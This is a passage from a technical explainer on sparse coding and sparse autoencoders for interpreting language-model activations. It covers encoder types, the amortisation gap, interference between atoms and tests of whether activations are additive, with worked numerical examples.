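The condition for unique coefficients depends on the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. If two different codes, each with at most $k$ active atoms, give the same $x$, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most $2k$ atoms that equals zero. No such combination exists if the spark is larger than $2k$, so the code is unique. The three atoms $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.71, 0.71)$ have a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness only for codes with one active atom. The guarantee doesn't cover a code that builds the point $(1, 1)$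 from the first two atoms, and the third atom alone gives a shorter code for that point.

Finding the spark of a large dictionary means searching through its subsets, so a second condition uses incoherence, which is easier to check. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap $|\langle d_i, d_j\rangle|$ between two different atoms of length 1. The code is unique if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right),$$

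and without noise, minimising the L1 norm then also finds it. The price of the easier check is a much weaker guarantee. With 16,000 atoms in 2,000 dimensions, geometry forces $\mu$ to be at least about 0.021, so the condition covers at most 24 active atoms, however well someone arranges the dictionary. Atoms in random directions almost certainly have a spark of 2,001, which makes codes with up to 1,000 active atoms unique, though not necessarily easy to find.

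For the atoms to be unique, they must also appear in different combinations. Suppose exactly two atoms are active at a time. The points built from atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane, those built from atoms 1 and 3 lie in another, and the two planes meet in the line along atom 1. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein used this idea to prove that if the spark is larger than $2k$ and the data include at least $k + 1$ points in general position for every combination of $k$ atoms, the dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its atoms. Real data will rarely meet this condition in full, since 16,000 atoms form 128 million pairs. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though some variety is essential. In Zhao's case of two features that always occur together, the data determine only the plane that the two atoms span, not their directions within it.

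The classical condition for NMF is separability, which has two forms. One requires every atom to have an entry of its own, such as a pixel that no other atom uses or a word that occurs in only one topic. The other requires every atom to appear alone in some data point. Neither form alone guarantees a unique factorisation. The data points $(2, 1)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 3)$ are exact non-negative sums of the first two, each of which appears alone, but also of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If both forms hold, the factorisation is unique up to order and scale. If only the second holds, a researcher can still single out one answer by requiring the atoms to be data points. This requirement is natural for some data, but not for face photographs if the atoms are parts such as noses, because no photograph shows a nose alone.

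For semi-non-negative factorisation, signs alone never single out a dictionary. Take any two atoms $d_1$ and $d_2$ and any small positive number $\delta$. Then

$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = z_1\,(d_1 - \delta d_2) + (z_2 + \delta z_1)\, d_2 .$$

Replacing $d_1$ with $d_1 - \delta d_2$ thus leaves every reconstruction unchanged and every coefficient non-negative. Sparsity can rule out the replacement if $d_1$ is sometimes active without $d_2$, because the new code uses two atoms for those data points instead of one. If $d_1$ is never active without $d_2$, the two codes have the same number of active atoms for every data point, so an L0 penalty cannot distinguish them.

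## How a sparse autoencoder differs from sparse coding

A sparse autoencoder has the same decoder as sparse coding, apart from the constant $b$, but it computes the coefficients differently. Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for each activation, whereas a standard SAE computes the whole code in one pass:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + h).$$

An SAE computes the coefficient of latent $i$ as $\max(0, \langle w_i, x\rangle + h_i)$, where $w_i$ is the latent's row of the matrix $W$ and $h_i$ is its bias. This formula does not include the other latents' coefficients, so an SAE can fail to find the terms of a sum even if the activations are exactly additive.

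### One pass instead of a search

In sparse coding, once one atom accounts for part of the activation, that part no longer contributes to the coefficients of overlapping atoms. In the earlier example of iterative soft thresholding, with $x = (1, 0)$ and the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the first step gave the code $(0.45, 0.25)$, and later steps removed the second coefficient. An SAE whose encoder rows are half the atoms and whose biases are $-0.05$ computes only that first step. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) similarly compares the ReLU encoder to LISTA without the repeated corrections, where LISTA is a network trained to imitate iterative soft thresholding.

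Training can produce better rows than these. The rows $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, with no biases, return the exact coefficients for any non-negative combination of the two atoms, because each row is perpendicular to the other latent's atom. Such rows exist because the two atoms are linearly independent. An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than the space has dimensions, so no choice of rows can cancel every overlap.

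Amortised inference uses one shared function instead of a separate search for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* gives two conditions for an amortisation gap of zero: the encoder must be expressive enough to return an optimal code for each activation, and training must find the weights that do so. Longer training can help only with the second condition.

The reason to accept a gap is that an SAE is faster than sparse inference. In one experiment on GPT-2, described below, sparse inference took 100 steps per batch, while the SAE took a single encoder pass.

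### L1, TopK and JumpReLU encoders

Let $v = Wx + h$ be the pre-activations, the numbers the encoder computes before it sets any of them to zero. The main types of SAE differ in how they compute the code from $v$ and how they keep it sparse.

The original type of sparse autoencoder applies a ReLU and adds an L1 penalty to the training loss, so it shrinks coefficients as L1 sparse coding does. If the activations are positive multiples of a single atom $d$ of length 1, an encoder with row $d$ and bias $-\lambda/2$ computes exactly the soft-thresholded coefficient. The bias that removes weak coefficients therefore also lowers the strong ones.

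A TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. This caps the number of active latents, so training doesn't need a penalty on their size, which would shrink the kept values. Makhzani and Frey proposed the method in 2013, and Gao and colleagues later used it for an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. The drawback is that $k$ is the same for every token, regardless of how many features the activation contains.

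A JumpReLU encoder gives each latent a threshold $\theta_i$. The coefficient equals $v_i$ if $v_i$ is above the threshold and is zero otherwise. This corresponds to the hard thresholding that an L0 penalty produces in sparse coding. The L0 count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and training uses an approximate one. The number of active latents can vary between tokens.

The three encoders treat the same pre-activations as follows, if the ReLU encoder has learned to subtract 0.1:

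| Projection onto the latent's row | ReLU with bias −0.1 | JumpReLU with threshold 0.45 | TopK with $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even without shrinkage, a coefficient can be wrong. The activation $(1.6, 0.8)$ is the sum of the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, each at strength 1. If the encoder's rows equal the atoms, both pre-activations are 1.6, because the atoms' overlap of 0.6 is added to each atom's true strength. TopK with $k = 2$ selects the right latents, but both coefficients are still 60% too large.

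### Additive data that a ReLU encoder cannot separate

If the atoms are $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and every activation is a positive multiple of one of them, then the data are exactly additive, with one active term per activation.

L1 sparse coding finds the right atom whenever the strength $s$ is above $\lambda/2$. For $x = s\,d_i$, it gives atom $i$ the coefficient $s - \lambda/2$, which leaves a residual of length $\lambda/2$ along $d_i$. Another atom would become active only if its projection onto the residual were above $\lambda/2$. The largest overlap between two atoms is 0.71, so that projection is at most $0.71\,\lambda/2$ and no other atom becomes active.

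A ReLU encoder cannot give the third atom a latent of its own. The proof takes two lines:

1. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + h)$ is zero at $(s, 0)$ and $(0, s)$ for every $s > 0$, then $w_1 \le 0$ and $w_2 \le 0$ (or a large $s$ would activate the latent), and $h \le 0$ (or a small $s$ would).
2. At $(s, s)$, the ReLU's input is therefore $w_1 s + w_2 s + h \le 0$, so the latent is zero on every multiple of $(1, 1)$ as well.

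An SAE can still reconstruct these data perfectly with two latents that copy $x_1$ and $x_2$, since $(s, s) = s\,d_1 + s\,d_2$. But its code would represent every instance of the third feature as the first two occurring together.

The proof also covers JumpReLU, because a threshold only shifts $h$. However, it assumes that the strengths cover the whole range from near zero upwards. If all the strengths lie between 1 and 1.3, a JumpReLU latent with row $d_3$ and a threshold of 0.95 separates the third atom, because the other two atoms never raise its pre-activation above 0.92 and the third atom always raises it to at least 1. In general, a ReLU or JumpReLU latent can separate the third atom only if the strongest input is less than 1.41 times as strong as the weakest.

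A TopK encoder with $k = 1$ and rows equal to the atoms has no such limit. For $x = s\,d_i$, the pre-activation is $s$ for latent $i$ and at most $0.71s$ for the others, so TopK always selects the correct latent and gives it the value $s$. A researcher who trained only a ReLU SAE on these data could wrongly conclude that the third feature has no direction of its own, when the failure is entirely due to the encoder.

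### Which data each encoder suits

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) generalise this kind of mismatch in *Projecting Assumptions*. They treat an encoder as a linear map followed by a projection, which moves the result to the nearest point in a permitted set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors must also have at most $k$ non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a step function that is a projection onto the values 0 and 1. Training an SAE is then sparse coding restricted to codes that the encoder can produce.

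The constraint determines the shape of the region in which a latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, this region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. Under TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents' pre-activations, and the regions are wedges or unions of wedges. In the three-atom example, the third latent's wedge covers all directions within 22.5 degrees of the diagonal. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in angle and, because $k$ is fixed, concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

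Hindupur and colleagues tested both limitations on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed the clusters at different distances from the origin so that a line could separate some of them from the rest but not others. They scored latents by F1, which combines the share of a latent's activations that fall on the concept with the share of the concept's points that activate the latent. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect score of 1 on a separable cluster, but no more than 0.5 on one that no line could separate. TopK latents scored somewhat poorly on both, at about the same level. In 128 dimensions, the five clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of directions, while the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders used more latents for clusters with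 more directions.

For such data, the researchers designed an encoder called SpaDE, which compares $x$ with a set of stored points by distance instead of projection. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster. On activations of the image model DINOv2, its latents were also the most specific to single image classes, with a perfect score for a few classes, such as gas pumps.

These results are evidence about clusters more than about sums, because the concepts in the experiments are mutually exclusive and no test activation combines several features. SpaDE is also not fully linear, since its coefficients always add up to 1 and doubling an activation therefore cannot double the code. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same contrast geometrically. The reconstructions of an ordinary SAE fill a cone, in which a vector can be scaled up without limit, while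 those of point-based methods stay inside a bounded polytope. An encoder that finds clusters better could therefore be a worse model of features that vary in strength.

### The amortisation gap theorem

The three-atom example has an unusual dictionary, in which one atom is a positive combination of the other two. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that one-pass encoders cannot recover all feature strengths for any overcomplete dictionary once two features can be active together. Their theorem concerns activations $x = As$ in $n$ dimensions, where the columns of $A$ are the directions of $m > n$ features and at most $K \ge 2$ of the strengths in $s$ are non-zero. It assumes that $A$ allows a search to recover $s$ exactly, and shows that no encoder of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$ recovers every such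 $s$.

The proof is short if the strengths are non-negative. Let $P = WA$, so that $P_{ij}$ is the response of latent $i$ to one unit of feature $j$. When feature $i$ is active alone at strength 1, latent $i$ must return 1, so $P_{ii} = 1$. When features $i$ and $j$ are both active at strength 1, latent $i$ must still return 1, so $P_{ii} + P_{ij} = 1$ and $P_{ij} = 0$. Because this holds for every pair, $P$ is the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But $WA$ passes through $n$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $n$, which is a contradiction.

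The error appears with three atoms at 120 degrees to each other, $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If only one feature is active, an encoder with these atoms as its rows recovers it exactly, because the other two pre-activations are negative and ReLU sets them to zero. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the pre-activations are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the encoder picks the right latents but gives them half the right strength. Non-negative sparse coding with a small penalty returns nearly 1 for both. TopK with $k = 2$ would make the same error as ReLU, and the argument about $P$ applies to it too, because the coefficients it keeps are still plain projections.

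The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible code, so it is consistent with earlier results by Rangamani and others, in which an autoencoder that starts close to the true dictionary recovers most randomly drawn codes with high probability. Only experiments can show how large the gap is in practice.

O'Neill and colleagues first used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. They compared the SAE with sparse coding and with an SAE whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. They scored each method by matching its latents to the true features and averaging the correlations between the coefficients. When they trained the encoders directly on the true codes, the widest encoder with a hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one, and the gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary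 but not the codes, the best method kept the SAE's dictionary and searched for each input's coefficients.

When neither the dictionary nor the codes were given, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods on coefficients. Sparse coding and the SAE with a hidden layer also learned atoms that matched the true ones about 10% better than the standard SAE's did. A weak encoder can thus harm the dictionary as well as the code, since training adjusts each atom using the encoder's coefficients. Part of sparse coding's lead may come from its ability to produce negative coefficients, which a ReLU encoder cannot do. About half of the true coefficients were negative because they were drawn from a normal distribution.

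They then trained dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on activations from one layer of GPT-2 Small, collected over 406 million tokens. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-4o explain 500 latents per method and had a second copy use each explanation to predict which new examples would activate that latent.

| Method | Normalised squared error | Mean L0 | Median F1 of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
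| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| SAE with a hidden layer in the encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer reconstructed these activations better than the standard encoder did, with fewer active latents. The sparse coding result is harder to interpret, because O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned that method for data of this size and none of its coefficients was exactly zero (the L0 of 19 ignores values below $10^{-5}$). They did not measure the gap for TopK or JumpReLU encoders. Nobody knows the true terms for GPT-2, so the F1 scores measure how well the explanations predict the latents, not whether the latents match the network's features.

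### Choosing atoms one after another

A middle course between one pass and a full search is matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built it into an SAE in place of the usual encoder. The resulting MP-SAE starts with the activation, minus a constant, as the residual. At each step it

1. projects the residual onto every atom and picks the atom with the largest projection,
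2. adds this projection to the atom's coefficient, and
3. subtracts the atom, multiplied by the projection, from the residual.

After each subtraction, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just picked. The reconstruction error cannot grow from one step to the next, and a researcher can change the number of steps after training. But each step compares the residual with the whole dictionary again, so the encoder needs much more computation than a standard one.

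On the three-atom data, the method picks the right atom at the first step and leaves no residual. For the two active features at 120 degrees, the first step gives one feature a coefficient of 0.5, the second gives the other 0.75, and the third raises the first feature's coefficient to 0.875. Both coefficients approach 1 as the steps continue. The amortisation gap theorem does not apply, because each projection after the first depends on which atoms the encoder has already picked.

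Costa, Fel and colleagues focused mainly on hierarchical concepts. Earlier work by Park and colleagues suggests that language models represent a general concept in a direction perpendicular to those of its special cases, which can overlap with each other. Suppose the atoms for "animal", "dog" and "cat" are $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and a text about a dog has the activation $(1, 0.5, 0)$. Projecting the activation onto all three atoms at once gives 1, 0.5 and 0.3, so "cat" gets a false signal. Matching pursuit first removes "animal", then picks "dog" with a coefficient of 0.5, which leaves nothing for "cat". With so few atoms, a standard encoder could also avoid the error by learning rows that differ from the atoms, but it can't do this for every atom when there are more atoms than dimensions.

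To test this, the researchers generated data from an artificial tree of concepts and varied how much the atoms within a level overlapped. They checked whether each SAE's dictionary reproduced these overlaps and whether it added false ones between levels. Only the MP-SAE reproduced the overlaps without adding false ones. The standard SAEs did not, nor did one with a training objective designed for hierarchies. On activations from CLIP, a model of images and text, the MP-SAE also found features common to both kinds of input that one-pass encoders missed.

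Costa, Fel and colleagues present these structures as lying outside the linear representation hypothesis, but they define the hypothesis to require that all feature directions are nearly perpendicular, which Olah's definition does not. A text about a dog is still represented as the sum of "animal" and "dog", and the MP-SAE's decoder still outputs a weighted sum of fixed atoms. The experiments are therefore evidence that the standard encoder does poorly at recovering the features in some sums, but not evidence against additive activations.

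### Features that are stored but hard to read

The limits of one-pass encoders arise from the difference between storing a feature and reading it, which Garg and colleagues call linear representation and linear accessibility. Feature $i$ is linearly accessible if there is a vector $b_i$ such that $|\langle b_i, x\rangle - s_i| < \varepsilon$ for every permitted input. When $k$ features are active at once, their bounds imply that the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with $k^2$ if the features are read linearly, but only with $k$ if they are read by a search.

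The upper bound for linear reading holds because random directions overlap very little when there are enough dimensions. If every two directions overlap by less than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features with strengths of at most 1 add less than $\varepsilon$ of interference to any reading. For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, some vector $b_i$ must respond noticeably to many other features with the same sign, so their interference accumulates. They also prove that the lower bound still holds if the task is only to tell whether each feature is present, and that adding a bias and an activation function does not help much. The same limit therefore applies to a ReLU latent, which is a linear reading with a bias and an activation function.

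These are guarantees for the worst possible combination of features. Vompa asks instead how many dimensions are enough for a typical input. If the directions are random and the set of active features is fixed independently of them, then all the readings are within $\varepsilon$ of the true strengths with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when, leaving aside noise,

$$n \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

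The required dimension now grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. For 20 active features out of 16,384, an error of at most 0.5 and a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives about 2,400 dimensions. Applying the same kind of bound to every pair of atoms, so that no combination of 20 can exceed this error, gives about 77,000. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, Vompa found the formula somewhat conservative. So a one-pass encoder could read most inputs reasonably well, even though it fails on some. But the result assumes that whether features occur together is unrelated to their directions. Real features such as "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and may have similar directions, which would make their interference systematic.

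According to O'Neill and colleagues, the 2023 Anthropic paper *Towards Monosemanticity* justified using a simple encoder because a stronger method might extract features that the network itself does not use. A neuron in the next layer applies a weighted sum, a bias and a non-linearity, just as an SAE latent does. If only a long search can recover a feature from the activation, a single neuron cannot detect it reliably, so the feature might be present in the data without playing any part in the network's computation.

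O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because activations in a language model result from many rounds of computation. Vompa adds that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can provably carry out LISTA-like iterative decoding over several layers. A feature that the next neuron cannot read might therefore still be available to later layers. But training may not produce a network that runs such an algorithm. The high F1 scores for the encoder with a hidden layer don't show whether the network uses the latents it finds, because they measure how well people or models can describe a latent. To find out, researchers would have to change the latents found by a stronger encoder and observe the network's output.

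The disagreement is partly about what the SAE is for. An SAE meant to recover all the terms of the sum needs an encoder at least as powerful as sparse coding. A one-pass encoder is better suited to listing what the next layer can read directly, and single neurons may also miss the features that this encoder misses because of interference.

### Interference between active atoms

The overlap between two atoms matters only if both are active in the same input. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore measure interference from the atoms and the coefficients together. For atoms of length 1, and leaving out the constant $b$, the squared length of the reconstruction is

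$$\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \Big\lVert \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i z_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} z_i z_j \langle d_i, d_j\rangle .$$

The first sum contains each latent's own term, and the second contains a cross term for each pair. With the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, both at strength 1, the own terms add up to 2 and the cross terms to 1.2, so the squared length of the combined vector $(1.6, 0.8)$ is 3.2. If the second atom is $(-0.6, 0.8)$ instead, the cross terms add up to −1.2 and the squared length falls to 0.8. The vectors add exactly in both cases.

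The effective interference of latents $i$ and $j$ is the average of $z_i z_j \langle d_i, d_j\rangle$ over the data. It equals the overlap of their atoms, times the share of inputs on which both latents are active, times the average product of their coefficients on those inputs. It is zero for latents that are never active together, even if their atoms point in nearly the same direction. Two pairs with the same overlap have the same effective interference if one is active together on 1% of inputs with an average product of 4 and the other on 4% of inputs with an average product of 1. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values constructive and negative ones destructive, but the sign doesn't indicate whether the interaction makes the reconstruction more accurate.

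An SAE's encoder affects how much its decoder's atoms can interfere with each other. Suppose the reconstruction error is perpendicular to the active atoms, as it is for the best least-squares code. Then the projection of $x$ onto an active atom equals that latent's coefficient plus the interference from the other active atoms. If the encoder's rows equal the atoms and there are no biases, the coefficient equals this projection, so the interference must add up to zero. If the active latents' coefficients also vary enough, atoms that are active together must be perpendicular. Less constrained encoders can compensate for overlap between atoms. A negative bias can subtract the average interference, although it cannot adapt to each input. A shorter row reduces the whole response. If rows and atoms can point in different directions, a row can be perpendicular to the other latents' atoms even though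 the atoms overlap.

Costa and Tolooshams trained versions of four SAE types on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The types were TopK; JumpReLU; BatchTopK, which caps the number of active latents per batch instead of per token; and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. All had 16,384 atoms and about 40 active latents per token. In the constrained versions, the overlap between atoms in general rose during training, but effective interference fell from an early peak, so atoms that were often active together did not become less perpendicular.

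| Encoder | What can offset the overlap | Atoms often active together |
|---|---|---|
| Rows equal to the atoms, no biases | Nothing | Nearly perpendicular, or at slightly obtuse angles |
| Rows equal to the atoms, with biases | The average interference, subtracted by the bias | Some overlap positively |
| Rows parallel to the atoms, of any length | A row shorter than 1 | Some overlap positively |
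| Rows independent of the atoms | Rows nearly perpendicular to the other atoms | Many overlap positively |

The trained biases and row lengths were close to the values needed to offset the average interference, most closely for TopK and BatchTopK. JumpReLU and Matryoshka deviated more because their reconstruction errors were further from perpendicular to the rows. The calculation of the offsetting values assumes a fixed set of active latents and a least-squares code, and the codes in the experiment were only approximately least-squares.

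Encoders with independent rows, the usual design, had the most constructive interference in all four types. The absolute values of the cross terms summed to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, but some terms cancelled, leaving a net contribution of about 15–25%. A large part of the activation's squared length belongs to pairs of latents, so a latent's own term $z_i^2$ is not its share of that length.

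## Whether activations are sparse sums of fixed directions

The second of the four claims, additive activations, is that the network's activations are themselves sparse sums of fixed directions. One test is to fit such a sum and measure how much of the activation it misses. A small error is weak evidence on its own, because every dataset has some dictionary that fits it.

### Why a good fit proves little

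Each data point can be encoded exactly with one active atom if the dictionary has an atom for every data point, or with at most $n$ active atoms if it has $2n$ atoms, pointing in both directions along each of the $n$ axes. The claim can therefore fail only if we limit the number of atoms, the number of active atoms and the size of the error together.

Limits on sparsity and reconstruction error can look strict but be easy to meet, even when the data has no features to find. Suppose 12 atoms in a plane point in directions 30 degrees apart. Every vector in the plane lies within 15 degrees of one of them, so a single active atom can capture at least 93% of the vector's squared length. For vectors in random directions, the average is about 98%.

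Higher dimensions make this harder. The best of 73,728 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions captures less than 1% of a random vector's squared length. But SAEs of this size often use a hundred or more atoms at a time, each with an adjustable coefficient, so it's hard to guess how well they would fit data without features. Researchers therefore need control data, ideally with the same mean and covariance as the activations.

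The fit could be much better than on the controls even if features don't add up. If activations formed tight clusters, one atom per cluster would give a small error, as in the earlier French-question example. Such a fit is evidence of sparsity, meaning that a few atoms from a limited dictionary are enough to reconstruct each activation. Evidence of linearity has to show that features occurring together produce the sum of the directions they have separately. A theory can also predict more than a good fit. For example, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that some features will reappear in every larger dictionary.

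### Comparing activations with control data

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, made an early comparison of this kind. They used sparse coding with a greedy search for the coefficients, so the limits of a one-pass encoder did not affect their results. They found the number of non-zero coefficients unreliable as a measure of sparsity and proposed two alternatives. With averages taken over the data, these are

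$$S = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\lVert z\rVert_1}{\operatorname{mean}\,\max_i z_i}, \qquad L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\left(\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right)}{\lambda\,\operatorname{mean}\,\max_i z_i}.$$

The average coefficient norm, $S$, counts active atoms in proportion to their strength. For a single activation with coefficients 2, 2 and 1, $S$ is 5/2, or 2.5 atoms. The normalised loss, $L_{\text{norm}}$, equals $S$ if the reconstruction is perfect and is larger otherwise, because it adds a penalty for the part of the activation that the sum misses.

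Deng and colleagues first tried both measures on artificial sparse sums with 1,024 random feature directions in 256 dimensions and a little noise. Each active feature had a strength between 0 and 1, so on average it counted as half a feature. Both measures were close to the true value up to about 20 and then levelled off. They also distinguished the sparse sums from three kinds of control data:

- Gaussian vectors,
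- vectors with random directions and heavy-tailed lengths, and
- vectors whose entries were all plus or minus the same number, chosen at random.

The count of non-zero coefficients failed to separate the heavy-tailed data reliably, and the ordinary loss failed on the Gaussian data.

The researchers then analysed token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before a language model's first layer. For models from the BERT, TinyStories and GPT families, the normalised loss was much lower than for Gaussian data and within the range where the loss had been accurate on artificial data. The fitted sums explained over 90% of the variance. The fit did not depend on having one atom per token, because the dictionaries had only eight times as many atoms as dimensions. For the smallest GPT-2, that would be about 6,000 atoms for 50,000 tokens.

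They also measured every layer of four small BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with sums that explained at least 98% of the variance. All layers were sparse by this measure. The embeddings were generally the sparsest, the middle layers were less sparse, and the last layers were sparser again.

These results support sparsity more than linearity. The controls did not include clusters, and the French-question data would have an average coefficient norm of 1, the lowest possible value. The controls also had equal variance in every direction, unlike most real activations, so covariance could explain part of the difference. Deng and colleagues described the normalised loss as a good estimate of the number of active features only if the linearity and sparsity assumptions hold.

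The models were also small, and the test may not work on larger ones. Deng and colleagues warned that sparse sums start to look Gaussian when there are far more features than dimensions. Doubling the number of features to 2,048 did not cause a problem, but superposition could allow a large model to have many more. Additive activations could then produce a result close to the Gaussian value.

### Adding known parts

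Researchers can test linearity directly by comparing the activation for two things together with the activations for each alone. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) did this with a vision transformer. One set of images showed an elephant, a pink ball, and both together, and another showed a dog, a cat, and both together.

They added the activations for the separate images and computed the cosine similarity between this sum and the activation for the combined image. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.) As a baseline, they used the similarity between the two separate activations. Over ten examples, the sum's similarity to the combined activation was significantly higher than the baseline ($p < 10^{-5}$). Adding the pixel values gave no significant improvement, so the additivity did not simply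 come from the images.

This is evidence about linearity but not about sparsity. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the test gives the same result for a sum and an average. If the network averaged the two activations, each feature would become weaker whenever another appeared, contrary to the additive model. The sample is also small, at ten pairs of objects.

Klindt and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect additivity. They assume that underlying variables generate the data, that the map from these variables to the network's representation is invertible, and that all the variables matter for the task. Under these assumptions, a classifier trained to the global optimum represents the variables linearly. It's unclear how closely a large language model meets these conditions.

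### What SAEs leave out

An SAE fails to reconstruct part of the activation, $e = x - \hat{x}$, which researchers sometimes call dark matter. If activations are sparse sums plus a little noise, we might expect a large enough dictionary to reduce this error to the level of the noise. Gao and colleagues measured how the error of their SAEs fell as the number of latents grew, and a power law plus a constant fit best. If this trend continued, some error would remain no matter how many latents the SAE had.

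*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) divides the error $e$ into a linear and a nonlinear part. The linear error is $Bx$, where $B$ is a linear map fitted to predict $e$ from $x$, and the nonlinear error is the remainder, $e - Bx$. The paper fits $B$ on 150,000 activations and tests it on another 97,000, using published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

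The linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE, and explained less for wider SAEs and those with more active latents. This is probably because the linear part of the error consists partly of features that the SAE has not learned. A linear map can pick out these features if they lie in directions that the learned ones hardly use. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) similarly reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text had smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs, and that a larger share of their error was nonlinear.

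In a middle layer of each Gemma model, the nonlinear error instead stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew more than tenfold, provided that the average number of active latents stayed the same. In other layers it fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, though this result rests on fewer SAEs. Larger SAEs also reconstructed poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues added each of the two parts of the error back to the reconstruction separately. Each part reduced the damage to the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to its size. The predictions therefore depend partly on what is in the nonlinear error, but this result doesn't show whether that error consists of features that add together.

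They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. They took this as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. The differences are small, though, and a sparse sum still explained 41% of the nonlinear error's variance.

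Engels and colleagues also tested the activations themselves, by checking how well a linear function of $x$ predicts $\lVert x\rVert^2$. The prediction can be exact if features are perpendicular and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength. For example, if $x$ has one entry for each of two features, with strengths 2 and 3, its squared length is 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present. Twice the first entry plus three times the second gives the same values. For real activations, the linear prediction was almost perfect, which Engels and colleagues called reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis.

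However, some data without features pass it too. Suppose every activation is a large constant vector $c$ plus a small random vector $u$. Then

$$\lVert c + u\rVert^2 = \lVert c\rVert^2 + 2\langle c, u\rangle + \lVert u\rVert^2 .$$

If $c$ is large enough, the last term hardly matters and the rest is linear in $u$. The test is therefore weak evidence for linearity unless researchers first remove the mean.

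### Does nonlinear error mean that activations are not additive?

Engels and colleagues considered a model in which an activation is a sparse sum plus a dense component, which could be noise or features that do not lie along fixed directions. In this model, a finite SAE makes errors because it has not learned some features, reconstructs others inaccurately, and misses the dense component. A larger dictionary should reduce the number of unlearned features, so an error that does not shrink must come from one of the other two sources. Error from the dense component would count against the linear additive assumption.

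But "nonlinear" describes how the error depends on $x$, not how the network represents features. A linear map can predict $x$ exactly from itself, so the part of $x - \hat{x}$ that no linear map of $x$ can predict equals the corresponding part of $\hat{x}$, with the opposite sign. The nonlinear error is thus the nonlinear part of the SAE's output. An autoencoder with no ReLU or other nonlinearity would have no nonlinear error on any data, additive or not.

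Perfectly additive data can also produce nonlinear error. Suppose every activation is $s\,d$ for a single atom $d$ of length 1, and the SAE subtracts 0.1 from each coefficient before applying a ReLU. The error has length $s$ up to $s = 0.1$ and then stays at 0.1. No linear function fits this curve exactly, so part of the error is nonlinear.

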